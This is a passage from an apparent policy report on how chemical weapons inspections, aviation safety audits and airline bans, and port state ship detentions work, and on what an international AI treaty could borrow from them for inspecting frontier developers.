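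Other countries have had decades to copy the arrangement, but largely have not. Argentina and Brazil, former nuclear rivals, came closest when they set up a joint inspectorate in 1991, but it reports to the two governments and cannot punish an operator. Britain left the arrangement when it left Euratom along with the EU, and at the end of 2020 its national regulator took over checking Sellafield's plutonium.

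## Chemical weapons inspectors in private plants

Few governments would let an outside body put managers into a company, as Euratom can, but the 193 states that have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention have agreed to let international inspectors into private chemical plants. The convention took effect in April 1997 and bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has no power over the companies it inspects. If a plant's owner refuses entry or makes nerve gas, only the host country's government can act, and only if it has passed a law that allows it to.

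The treaty covers ordinary companies because many ingredients of chemical weapons have civilian uses. Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and dyes, and one chemical step from mustard gas. Phosgene killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. A government that wanted a secret arsenal could hide much of the work in a pesticide factory.

### How an inspection comes about

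The treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 holds nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 holds chemicals such as thiodiglycol, and Schedule 3 holds chemicals such as phosgene, which industry often makes in large quantities. The inspectors can also visit plants that make more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals a year, or more than 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Most of these plants make nothing suspicious, but a government could adapt the equipment in some of them to make weapons.

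Companies report to a national authority, an office that each member state must set up to deal with the OPCW. In Britain the office is part of the energy ministry and collects figures from about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). British law requires companies to supply the figures and let OPCW inspectors in to check them. The government must send the OPCW each year's totals within 90 days of the end of the year, and declare the next year's planned work with listed chemicals 60 to 90 days before that year begins.

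The OPCW then chooses which Schedule 2 plants to visit by risk, and most of the others by a weighted random draw. The treaty caps yearly visits to a country's Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical plants at three plus 5 percent of the number of such plants, up to a total of 20. Britain declared about 70 of these plants for 2024 and received the maximum of six visits. A country with 1,000 plants could receive only 20, so the countries with the largest industries have the smallest share of their plants inspected.

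The government gets 48 hours' notice of a visit to a Schedule 2 plant and five days' notice for a Schedule 3 or unlisted-chemical plant. National officials escort the inspectors, who tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration, and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. The inspectors may stay for up to four days at a Schedule 2 plant but normally only one day at the others. They discuss their preliminary findings with the government and the company before they leave, and finish a report within ten days. The government can add comments, and the report and any comments must reach the OPCW's Director-General within 30 days of the inspection.

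In 2024 the inspectors made 200 such visits, the OPCW (2025) reports. That was 3.9 percent of the plants open to inspection.

| Type of plant | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Average wait between visits at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 (39%) | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 (18%) | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 (3%) | 37 years |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 (3%) | 32 years |

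The OPCW made 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, and about 80 a year during the pandemic. Even at the old rate, the chance of detection (p in the deterrence formula) would be low for most plants. If plants were chosen purely at random, a company making unlisted chemicals would have about a 27 percent chance of being inspected in ten years. Inspectors took samples on only six of the 200 visits in 2024, and otherwise relied on records and what they could see.

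Inspectors recommended adding information to declarations after 108 of the 200 inspections, and 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention. Three more inspections took place at plants that were not open to inspection, because of mistakes in their declarations. None of the 200 ended with an "uncertainty", the OPCW's term for a doubt about whether a plant complies with the treaty.

#### When the state does nothing

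If a report contains an uncertainty, the Director-General asks the government to clear it up. If the government can't or won't, the matter goes to the OPCW's Executive Council of 41 governments. The treaty sets notice periods and report dates, but no deadline for the government to correct the company. The Council can ask the government to put things right. If the government refuses, the full membership can suspend the state's rights in the organisation or, as the IAEA's Board does, take the case to the Security Council.

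The members first suspended a state's rights in 2021, acting against Syria, whose air force had dropped sarin and chlorine. In July 2020 the Council gave the government 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, and the members took away Syria's vote 286 days after that decision. Losing the vote had little effect on the government. According to the OPCW, Syria was still refusing to admit its investigators in 2024, the year the regime fell. Syria's chemical weapons belonged to the state, so the case is weak evidence of how governments would treat a private company that broke the rules. No public case of that kind has tested the procedure.

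For suspicious sites, the treaty has a stronger tool called a "challenge inspection". Any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, with 12 hours' notice, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. No member requested one in the treaty's first 27 years. A government that does so must publicly accuse another, risks a retaliatory request, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. Designers of an AI treaty should not count on a power that works only if one government is willing to accuse another.

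### Article VII

Inspections would not have caught Aum Shinrikyo, the best-known private maker of nerve gas. The Japanese sect made sarin in its own compound near Mount Fuji and killed more than 20 people with it in 1994 and 1995. Police need a law specifically banning the making of sarin to act before anyone has died, but Japan's parliament did not pass one until weeks after the attack on the Tokyo subway.

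Article VII of the Convention is meant to close this gap. Each state must make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do anything the treaty forbids states to do. It must also set up the national authority, tell the OPCW what laws it has passed, and help other members with legal matters. *Achieving Effective Action on Universality and National Implementation* (Spence, 2005) reprints the article in full.

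The article also requires a state to apply its criminal law to its citizens abroad, but this covers only "natural persons", meaning human beings. If a company moves forbidden work to a foreign subsidiary, that work therefore falls under the law of the country where the subsidiary operates. This matters less for chemical weapons because nearly every country has joined the convention. An AI treaty with twenty members would leave developers many more places to move, so it would need to cover companies as well as people.

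### The American law

The United States is a good test of how the link works when a powerful state accepts it reluctantly, because it had a large chemical industry and a Senate that distrusted the treaty. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect, and attached 28 conditions. Congress passed the implementing act 18 months later, in October 1998, as part of a huge spending bill. Inspectors first entered American industrial plants in 2000, after the government had written the detailed regulations.

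The act makes it a federal crime to develop, make, hold or use a chemical weapon, or to help someone else do so, and lets the government seize and destroy such weapons. Officials first ask a company for permission to inspect. If it refuses, they need a warrant, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors must have one when an employer turns them away. A routine inspection needs only an administrative warrant, which a judge can grant without evidence of wrongdoing because the plant falls under a neutral inspection scheme. A challenge inspection needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. The treaty does not require the country requesting the inspection to show probable cause, so an American judge could in principle block a visit that the treaty requires.

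Anyone who wilfully refuses or obstructs an inspection faces a civil penalty, which the 1998 act set at up to $25,000 for each day of the violation. A month's refusal would cost at most $750,000, which a large company could easily pay. A knowing violation can also bring up to a year in prison, which is likely to worry executives more.

Companies got strong protection for their trade secrets. The government must keep the information it collects confidential, and a company can claim compensation from it if OPCW staff leak valuable secrets. At the Senate's insistence, samples may not leave the country. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2003 report *Chemical Weapons Convention*, supporters of the treaty thought the sampling rule would undermine confidence in the results. They also thought the compensation clause required too little proof from companies and would invite unfounded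 claims, and they objected to an exemption for by-products and waste streams, which the drafters had written mainly to spare paper manufacturers.

The most controversial clause in the American law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The treaty contains no right to refuse, so using the clause could put the country in breach. No president is known to have used it, but critics feared that other governments would write the same exception into their own laws. Presidents would be far more tempted to use such a clause under an AI treaty. The armed forces use frontier developers' models, so a president could plausibly claim that almost any inspection of those companies threatened national security.

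#### Bond v. United States

The hardest test of the act's criminal provisions was the prosecution of Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania. After learning that her husband had made her best friend, Myrlinda Haynes, pregnant, Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer and bought another toxic chemical online. Over several months she spread them on Haynes's car door, mailbox and front doorknob. Haynes noticed the powder nearly every time, and her only injury was a minor burn on her thumb. Postal inspectors filmed Bond planting the chemicals, and federal prosecutors charged her with using a chemical weapon. She received a six-year prison sentence.

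The wording of the act supported the prosecutors. It follows the treaty in defining a toxic chemical as one that can kill or harm people or animals through its effect on living processes, unless the user has a peaceful purpose. But in 2014 all nine justices of the Supreme Court sided with Bond. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, wrote that the government's reading would make a parent a criminal for considering poisoning the children's goldfish with vinegar. He held that Congress had not clearly meant the act to replace state law on ordinary assaults. The other three thought the act did cover Bond's conduct, but that the Constitution did not allow it to.

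The decision did not affect the inspections, and it probably left the United States in compliance with the treaty, since Pennsylvania could have prosecuted Bond for assault. But it narrowed the act's reach. Federal prosecutors now have to show more than that a case fits the definition, and a person who uses a poison on a small scale can argue that the offence is purely local.

A law on AI companies would have a firmer legal basis, because a developer that sells its model in all fifty states is plainly engaged in interstate commerce, which Congress can regulate without relying on a treaty. But legislators who copied a broad treaty phrase such as "dangerous capability" into a criminal statute would risk having a court narrow it. A ban on a specific act, such as releasing a model before an independent test, would leave a judge less to interpret.

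### States that joined without passing laws

Many other members had no law for a court to interpret. The OPCW's *Report on National Implementation Measures* (2003) found that in September 2003, more than six years after the treaty took effect, only 51 of 153 states had legislation covering all the areas the OPCW considered essential. The OPCW had written to 97 governments that summer to ask about their progress, and 33 replied. The United Kingdom told the members' first review conference that the situation was "profoundly troubling" and did little to deter terrorism.

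In October 2003 the members adopted the OPCW's *Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2003), which asked states to name the help they needed, set themselves target dates, and pass their laws by November 2005. If necessary, the members would then "consider and decide on any appropriate measures". A US embassy cable, published in Scoop's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, describes how India and Iran threatened to block the plan until diplomats settled its wording on the deadline and these measures.

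| Date | Member states | With full legislation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | 145 | 39 | 27% |
| September 2003 | 153 | 51 | 33% |
| October 2004 | 166 | 52 | 31% |
| July 2013 | 189 | 107 | 57% |
| July 2025 | 193 | 130 | 67% |

The OPCW changed its definition of full legislation in 2013, so the earlier and later rows are only roughly comparable. In the plan's first year, the number of states with full legislation rose by one while 13 states joined the treaty, so the share fell. Spence lists the causes the OPCW identified, mainly ignorance of the treaty's requirements, other priorities, and a lack of money and experience. Only 46 states had told the OPCW of any steps or target dates.

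When the deadline arrived, the members declared the plan a success and set new dates. The OPCW's *Follow-up to the Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII* (2005) instructed the Council to consult states that had submitted nothing and ask them to "redress the situation", but it included no penalty. Three years later, 72 states still had not sent the OPCW the text of any implementing law.

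This mostly fits Chayes and Chayes's account, since a small country with few lawyers and no chemical industry isn't defying anyone by failing to pass a law. The share of members with the required laws rose slowly from a third to two thirds, which also supports their view that help and reminders work in the end. But the treaty's incentives suggest another explanation. Members may not sell Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside the treaty, which gave governments with a chemical trade a good reason to join. They had no such reason to pass the laws afterwards, because a member with no legislation can buy the same chemicals as a member with a complete set. Members could have made the trade depend on having a working law, but they never did.

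By July 2025, 27 states had still reported no implementing law, though 25 of them said they had a draft, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). These figures are self-reported by governments. For industry, the more important figure is that 118 states reported laws giving inspectors full access to plants. Eighty states have plants open to inspection, but the two groups are not the same, and some states with declarable plants have not reported the extra laws they need.

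National laws also go out of date. After Russian agents used the nerve agent Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England in 2018, the members added this family of chemicals to Schedule 1. The change bound every state from June 2020. Five years later, 82 of the 193 had brought it into their own law or had laws that updated automatically. Another 12 were working on it, and the remaining 99 had not done so or had not told the OPCW. Some states avoid the problem with a law that refers directly to the treaty's list, so the law changes whenever the list does.

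### What would carry over to AI developers

An AI treaty would need the same gateway in national law, but in far fewer countries. The OPCW deals with 193 legislatures and 5,072 plants, while nearly all the frontier developers are in the United States and China. Two hundred inspections a year would allow ten visits to each of 20 developers. But a single missing law would do far more harm. Eritrea has not reported starting to draft a chemical weapons law, which hardly affects the inspection of industry, whereas an AI treaty without an American law would miss most of the frontier developers.

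AI inspectors could also use the chemical inspectors' ways of protecting secrets. Chemical inspectors can analyze samples at the plant, with software that reports only matches with listed chemicals. AI inspectors could similarly run their tests on a developer's own computers and take away only the results. The developer would still face a greater risk than a chemical company does, because a stolen recipe costs its owner money, while someone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) has the dangerous model itself.

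Chemicals are much easier to check than a model's behaviour. A substance is either on the list or not, a laboratory can identify it, and it leaves traces in pipes and drains. Whether a model will help someone build a weapon may depend on how the user phrases the request and what tools the model has. A user may also be able to retrain a published model after the inspectors have approved it. A clean test result shows only that the inspectors did not find the behaviour in their tests.

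Even counting chemicals is hard. When one member state exports a listed chemical to another, both must declare the shipment, which should let the OPCW catch errors. In the declarations for 2023, the two states' figures did not match for 567 of the 807 transfers above the reporting threshold.

Computing power is the closest equivalent in AI to a chemical's tonnage. A treaty could require developers to declare every training run above a set number of operations, like the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and inspectors could compare the declaration with the developer's chips and electricity bills. The threshold would work much like the 200-tonne one for organic chemicals, which inspectors use to decide where to look. They would have to test the model to learn whether it was safe.

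Annual reporting would also be far too slow. The OPCW may not learn of a chemical company's January production until the end of March the following year, almost 15 months later, while OpenAI's agent needed about an hour in the Medicare portal. The rule for Schedule 1 chemicals suits AI better. A state must tell the OPCW at least 30 days before it sends any to another member, and a treaty could require similar notice before a developer starts a large training run or releases a model.

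## Aviation audits and airline bans

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that sets safety standards for international flights, audits governments on whether they supervise their airlines properly. It does not inspect the airlines themselves, whereas the OPCW's inspectors do enter companies' plants. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, fine an airline or overrule a national regulator. But other governments decide which airlines can land at their airports, so one bad audit can stop a country's airlines from opening new routes within days.

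The legal basis for airline bans is the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that created ICAO. An airline needs a foreign government's permission to run scheduled flights to that country. Governments must accept each other's certificates for aircraft and crews, but only if the issuing state's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. When an audit shows that a state falls short, every other member has a lawful reason to refuse that state's airlines without waiting for an ICAO vote. Some proposals for an international AI body borrow this model, in which the body certifies states as adequate regulators and leaves them to regulate the firms.

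### How ICAO scores a government

Fatal accidents were becoming more common in the late 1980s and 1990s, and governments expected growing traffic to make the problem worse. ICAO began voluntary, confidential assessments in 1997 and replaced them with an audit programme for all members in 1999. According to ICAO, it had audited 187 of its 193 members by January 2025, and those 187 oversee 99 percent of international air traffic.

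Auditors look at eight elements of a state's system, from its aviation law and the qualifications of its inspectors to whether it fixes the safety problems it finds. ICAO's *Overview of USOAP CMA* (2023), a set of training slides, gives the total number of questions as 790. The state passes or fails each one, and its score is

score = (satisfactory answers ÷ questions that apply) × 100.

A country without aircraft factories can skip the questions about aircraft design. If 700 questions apply and the state satisfies the auditors on 490, it scores 70 percent. The state has to show evidence for its answers, so a regulator that says it inspects airlines but has no records of the inspections fails that question.

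ICAO can also demand information between audits, and a state normally has a month to answer. If the state doesn't reply, ICAO marks it as failing every question concerned, much as Baker and colleagues suggest for AI inspections.

ICAO's auditors may visit an airline, but anything they find there counts against the government, not the airline. The 2011 edition of ICAO's *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Manual*, since replaced, gave the government 45 days to submit a plan for fixing the problems. If the government made no progress, ICAO could monitor it more closely or arrange technical and financial help. The manual contained no penalties, and it left the state to decide how to fix the problems as a matter of sovereignty.

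### Significant safety concerns

ICAO has a faster procedure for a "significant safety concern", which arises when a state lets an airline, airport or other licence holder keep operating below the minimum requirements and this creates an immediate risk to international flights. The lead auditor tells the state as soon as the team sees the problem, so the state can start fixing it during the audit.

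| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| An ICAO committee confirms or dismisses the concern | 15 days |
| The state sends evidence that it has fixed the problem | 15 days |
| If the evidence is inadequate, ICAO alerts all member states | No fixed period |
| ICAO puts a red flag beside the state's name on its public website | If the problem remains after 90 days |

Other governments can therefore learn of a concern about a month after the auditors first raise it. The procedure sets no deadline for fixing the problem, so ICAO's time limits, like the IAEA's detection goals, cover only the early steps.

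Governments accepted this publicity only gradually. Until 2005 they saw only summaries of each other's audits, and ICAO did not start showing the public which states had unresolved concerns until about 2014. Such concerns are rare. ICAO's public list had about half a dozen states when it added Russia in mid-2022.

A concern means that nobody can rely on the government to notice safety problems in the airlines, but the published notice warns that a concern "does not necessarily indicate a particular safety deficiency" in them.

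### The American rating and the European list

In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel near New York and crashed, killing 73 people. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), then began to check whether foreign regulators met ICAO's standards, starting with visits to 12 countries. It has published the results since 1994, and it puts countries that meet the standards in Category 1 and the rest in Category 2. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* describes the test, which uses the same eight elements as ICAO's audits but relies on the FAA's own assessment.

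Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. American airlines also cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers. Service stays at that level while the FAA discusses its findings with the foreign regulator, and the FAA may inspect the country's aircraft more often when they land, according to Imibo's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA)*. If the talks fail, the FAA can recommend that the US government withdraw the airlines' permission to operate.

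The procedure can take months. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the FAA assessed Costa Rica in October 2018 and discussed the results with the country's regulator in February 2019. The FAA downgraded Costa Rica that May.

The European list also grew out of a crash. In January 2004 an Egyptian Flash Airlines plane crashed into the Red Sea with 148 people on board, most of them French tourists. Switzerland had barred the airline from its airspace in 2002 over safety problems, but the passengers had no way of knowing this. An EU law of December 2005 created a common, public list of banned airlines, and the first edition appeared in 2006.

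The European Commission decides which airlines go on the list, with advice from a committee of national experts that normally meets two or three times a year. An emergency procedure covers urgent cases.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it judges | The foreign regulator | The foreign regulator, or a single airline |
| Existing flights | Continue | Stop |
| New flights | Barred | Barred |
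| Exceptions for good airlines | None from the freeze | Possible |

In June 2026 the European Commission's list of banned airlines had 154 names, down from the 169 that Euro Weekly News' *Flying abroad in 2026?* (2026) counted in January. The total was still 154 in November, according to KT Press' *All Tanzanian, Congolese Airlines Banned From EU Skies* (2026). Of these, 126 are on the list because the Commission considers the regulators in their 16 home countries inadequate. The other 28, most of them Russian, were listed individually. Air Express Algeria was added in June after the EU's aviation safety agency rejected its application to fly to Europe, while the national carrier, Air Algérie, continues to fly there.

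The list also affects flights outside Europe. In a survey reported in the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026), only 8 percent of Europeans said they would still book with a listed airline. A tourist planning a safari may therefore avoid a Tanzanian airline's domestic flights, which the EU has no power to stop.

An advantage of this arrangement is that many governments can act. Suppose ten foreign governments each have a 20 percent chance of restricting a country's airlines after a bad audit. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. These numbers are invented, and in practice the decisions aren't fully independent, because governments watch what Washington and Brussels do. In the deterrence formula, having more governments able to act raises q, the chance that a state acts on a finding, without help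 from the home state. But the penalty F is smaller, because the airline loses only one market.

### Thailand from 2015 to 2025

ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015 and found that its aviation department was not supervising airlines adequately. The country met only 21% of the criteria, according to Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand*. The weaknesses included the regulator's legal power to enforce safety rules, according to The Nation's *FAA upgrades Thailand to CAT1, Clears Thai Airlines for US flights*. Thailand did not fix the worst problems in time, and ICAO issued a significant safety concern. ICAO posted the red flag on its website on 18 June, so its alert to other governments would have gone out 90 days earlier, on 20 March.

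| Date | Event | Days since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2015 | ICAO alerts other governments | 0 |
| 18 June 2015 | ICAO makes the concern public | 90 |
| 1 December 2015 | FAA lowers Thailand to Category 2 | 256 |
| 6 October 2017 | ICAO removes the red flag | 931 |
| 22 April 2025 | FAA restores Category 1 | 3,686 |

The same ICAO finding led to different responses in Japan, the United States and Europe. Japan acted quickly, refusing by the end of March 2015 to let Thai airlines add flights. The FAA took longer because it made its own assessment. It lowered Thailand's rating over a shortage of technical staff and problems with certifying the transport of hazardous goods, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). The EU considered Thailand in December 2015 and left Thai airlines off its list of banned airlines, but continued its monitoring.

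Fixing the problems took much longer. Thailand created a new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT), which wrote new regulations, hired and trained inspectors, and made every airline that flew abroad reapply for its operating certificate. Airlines that had not been recertified by September 2017 had to stop flying internationally. ICAO's team returned later that month to check the work, and ICAO removed the red flag on 6 October, according to CAAT's *Thailand red flag lifted*.

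ICAO's finding led to enforcement against companies only when Thailand recertified its airlines. ICAO had no power to examine a Thai airline's certificate, but the Thai government did, and it used that power after foreign governments had made inaction expensive.

Thailand was still far from full compliance when ICAO lifted the flag. CAAT reports 572 open ICAO findings in 2015 and 463 after the 2017 visit, a 19 percent reduction. The flag marks an immediate danger, so ICAO can lift it while hundreds of less serious faults remain.

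The government hoped to recover the American rating by 2018, according to Aviación al Día's *FAA Restores Thailand's Top Aviation Safety Rating After a Decade* (2025), but did not do so until 2025. The FAA's reassessment began in November 2024 and produced 36 findings, which the regulator then worked through, according to CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025). The Nation links the 36 findings to the 2015 downgrade, but CAAT is probably more reliable because it had to fix them. The reassessment and fixes took about five months, so most of the delay came before the American assessors returned.

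One likely reason for the delay is that the American downgrade did Thailand little harm. Thai Airways ended its last American route, to Los Angeles, in late 2015, and no airline was flying between the two countries when the rating was restored, according to ch-aviation's *FAA reinstates Thailand's IASA Category 1* (2025). By contrast, Thai airlines wanted to grow in Japan. India and Mexico, which have far more traffic with the United States than Thailand does, recovered their top ratings sooner, which fits this explanation. India lost its rating in January 2014 and regained it in about 14 months, and Mexico, downgraded in 2021, took 28. The pandemic, which hit air travel in the middle of Thailand's wait, may account for part of the difference.

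Thai airlines kept flying most of their existing routes throughout. A freeze on growth is a strange response to an immediate danger, since passengers on existing flights face the same risk as passengers on new ones would. But it is easier for governments to impose quickly than a ban on existing flights, because it leaves no passengers stranded.

### Do audits and bans make flying safer?

Most of the evidence comes from ICAO. Its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, compares the number of fatal accidents since 1975 with a projection based on the lowest accident rate of 1975 to 1999. Actual accidents have fallen well below the projection. ICAO credits the audits along with better technology and other safety measures, but the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

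It would be very hard to prove that a ban changed one country's accident rate, because fatal accidents are so rare. Suppose the country's airlines make 100,000 flights a year and have one fatal accident per million flights, or about one a decade. If a ban halved the risk, they would have about one every two decades, and researchers would need a very long time to distinguish that change from luck.

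ICAO's scores are a quicker but less direct measure. Among the 159 states ICAO has checked under its current method, the average score rose from 62.5 percent in 2014 to 68.7 percent in 2024.

| What the state must have | Average score in 2014 | In 2024 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | +4.4 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | +9.1 |
| A working regulator | 60.8 | 72.6 | +11.8 |
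| Qualified staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | +14.7 |
| Technical guidance | 63.8 | 71.7 | +7.9 |
| Licensing | 69.4 | 74.0 | +4.6 |
| Surveillance of licence holders | 58.6 | 63.1 | +4.5 |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 | +2.0 |

States improved most at hiring and organising, and least at making companies fix the problems inspectors find. Chayes and Chayes warned that a state can pass laws and set up offices without changing what companies do, and these figures suggest the warning applies to aviation. The comparison is rough because ICAO revised its questions during the decade.

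Repeat audits also had mixed results. Scores rose in 50 of them, by 21 points on average, and fell in 39, by an average of 15 points. ICAO reads this as a sign that the programme works, but the falls suggest that a state that repairs its system under pressure may let it decay afterwards. ICAO also chooses which states to audit partly by risk, and some of those with poor scores would probably have improved anyway.

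The evidence is better that regulators change their behaviour when flights are at stake. Kyrgyzstan's airlines were on the EU list from its first edition in 2006 until June 2026. ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026) reports that the country's regulator recently suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving seven, as part of its effort to end the ban. The Commission did not have to decide which airlines to suspend.

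The threat of a downgrade can have an effect before anyone carries it out. India's regulator audited four of the country's airlines in August 2026, three months before an FAA team was due to assess the regulator. Given its timing, the audit may have been partly for show, but Tripathi (2026) reports in *DGCA finds ‘serious findings in top airlines’ during audit* that the inspectors had serious findings and that the airlines had to respond.

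### Punishing airlines for their regulator's failures

The EU banned Air Tanzania in December 2024 over concerns about that airline's safety, and in June 2025 it extended the ban to every airline with a Tanzanian certificate. The list names 34 of them, but TanzaniaInvest's *EU Ban on 34 Tanzania Airlines Remains in Place* (2026) notes that an airline can be listed without having failed a safety assessment. The Commission may not know the details of every airline it bans this way, according to the European Commission's *EU Air Safety List*.

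Banning all of a country's airlines because its regulator is careless is unfair to the careful ones. The EU's defence is that an operating certificate is only as reliable as the office that issued it, and that foreign inspectors cannot easily supervise every airline. The EU can, however, exempt airlines that satisfy it individually, and it has exempted TAAG Angola Airlines and Heli Malongo from its ban on Angolan airlines. A banned airline can also sometimes rent an approved airline's aircraft and crew. A fair system would give every airline a quick way to apply for an exemption, but the EU's committee meets too seldom to guarantee that.

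Smaller and poorer countries bear most of the bans. Twelve of the 16 countries on the EU list are in Africa. ICAO's audit results partly justify this, since its West and Central African region averages 36 percent for resolving safety problems, compared with 70 percent for its European and North Atlantic region. But a ban does not give a poor regulator the inspectors it lacks. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has been on the list since 2006, and its airlines still carry domestic passengers, whom a ban from European airspace does not protect.

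Help can arrive late, as it did in Tanzania. European experts visited in September 2026, 15 months after the national ban began, to assess the country's corrective measures, and confirmed €2 million in support. The ban remains in place. Small states can also share inspectors through a regional body, although each remains responsible for its own airlines. Treaty scholars who prefer help to punishment would spend more money on such arrangements, and the Congolese case suggests they are right about countries where the threat of a ban has already failed.

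Large states seem to escape downgrades and bans more easily. India and Mexico have been downgraded, so size alone does not protect a country. The EU also put 21 Russian airlines on its list in 2022, as Travel Tomorrow reported. But Russia had begun letting its airlines fly foreign-owned aircraft without valid airworthiness certificates, and the EU had already closed its airspace to them over the invasion of Ukraine, so it had little to lose by listing them. No government has taken similar action against the United States or China. ICAO does audit the FAA, and The Air Current reported that a recent audit found no significant safety concern, at a time when American politicians were criticising the FAA's supervision of Boeing.

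Boeing also provides the best example of other states acting when a powerful home state hesitates. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. The two crashes killed 346 people. China grounded the model on 11 March and the EU on 12 March. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, waited until 13 March. Each government could close its own airspace to the plane without downgrading the American regulator or waiting for an ICAO audit.

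## Port inspections that hold a ship until it is repaired

Under port state control, officials in foreign ports board ships and can hold any they find dangerous until the owner has repaired it. They judge the ship itself, whereas a ban on a country's airlines usually rests on a judgement about its regulator. The official who finds the fault can also stop the ship, so nobody has to persuade another government to act.

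The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, sets the safety and pollution rules for merchant ships. The flag state, the country where a ship is registered, has the main responsibility for enforcing them, according to Maritime Cyprus' *IMO* (2026), a summary of the agency's latest inspection procedures. Owners can choose among many registries, so a strict registry may lose customers to a lenient one. Many flag states also leave the technical checks to private classification societies, which the shipowners pay. According to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)271* (2023), the European Commission's case for a new law, some flag states let substandard ships sail under their flags and others cannot enforce the rules.

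But merchant ships have to enter ports to earn money, and in port they are on another state's territory, as the officer of the *Lotus* was in Constantinople. A British official can therefore detain a Panamanian ship in Hull. In 1978, eight North Sea states agreed to coordinate their port inspections. Fourteen European countries signed a broader agreement in 1982, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), which now has 27 active members, including Canada. *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections* (Mejia, Cariou and Wolff, 2010) counts nine regional agreements of this kind, covering almost every maritime country.

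The Paris MoU is a voluntary agreement between maritime authorities. National laws give the inspectors their powers, and an EU directive obliges EU members to inspect. The European Commission could therefore sue an EU country that stopped checking ships. Outside the EU, the main safeguard against lax inspections at one port is that the ship will soon call at another.

### From a risk score to a repair

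The inspectors share a database called THETIS, which the European Maritime Safety Agency runs. Each day it recalculates every ship's risk from the ship's type, age, flag, classification society and operating company, and from its faults and detentions over the past 36 months. High-risk ships are due for inspection six months after their last one, standard-risk ships after 12 months and low-risk ships after 36, according to *MSN 1832 (M) Amendment 2 The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations* (2025), a notice from Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency.

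The flag's part of the score comes from a statistical test. The Paris MoU treats a detention rate of 7 percent as normal, and blacklists a flag whose ships have had more detentions over three years than chance would explain. For a flag with N inspections, the limit is

0.07 × N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93).

Ships under Cameroon's flag had 138 inspections from 2023 to 2025, which gives a limit of about 15 detentions. They had 44, according to Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Norway's ships had 23 detentions in 1,742 inspections. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register ships for owners from all over the world and are on the white list of good performers, so a registry open to foreigners is not necessarily careless.

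On board, the inspector checks the certificates and looks over the bridge, engine room, crew quarters and, where possible, the cargo holds. If the ship seems to fall well short of the rules, a more detailed inspection follows. High-risk ships, and tankers, bulk carriers and passenger ships more than 12 years old, get an expanded inspection and may not leave until it is finished. Inspectors on board find problems that an audit of documents would miss. After a campaign on ballast water in late 2025, Paris MoU (2026) reported that ships generally had the right papers, but that equipment was often faulty and crews did not always know the procedures.

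The inspector then grades the faults. The owner can correct minor ones later, and the next inspector in the region checks that they were corrected. If a fault is clearly hazardous to safety, health or the environment, the inspector detains the ship. The port authority must tell the flag state at once, but does not need its consent. The owner can appeal, but under EU law this does not suspend the detention, whereas an appeal against a Euratom sanction does suspend the sanction.

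British inspectors detained the *Themis*, a ship registered in the Marshall Islands, at Immingham on 17 July 2024. They had found 19 faults, and *Foreign flagged ships detained in the UK during July 2024*, an official list, gives the two that justified detention. The emergency fire pump or its pipes did not meet the rules, and neither did the company's safety management system. The ship was free to leave on 20 July. The steps after detection took three days, including the repairs, compared with 148 days in the invented AI example at the start.

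Detentions vary in length. The Black Sea MoU's *Monthly list of releases from detention* (2026) gives detention dates for ships in a neighbouring region. In a sample of 27 ships from the January to March 2026 lists, 14 were released within five days, counting the first and last day. The longest detention, of a container ship flying Cameroon's flag, lasted 278 days.

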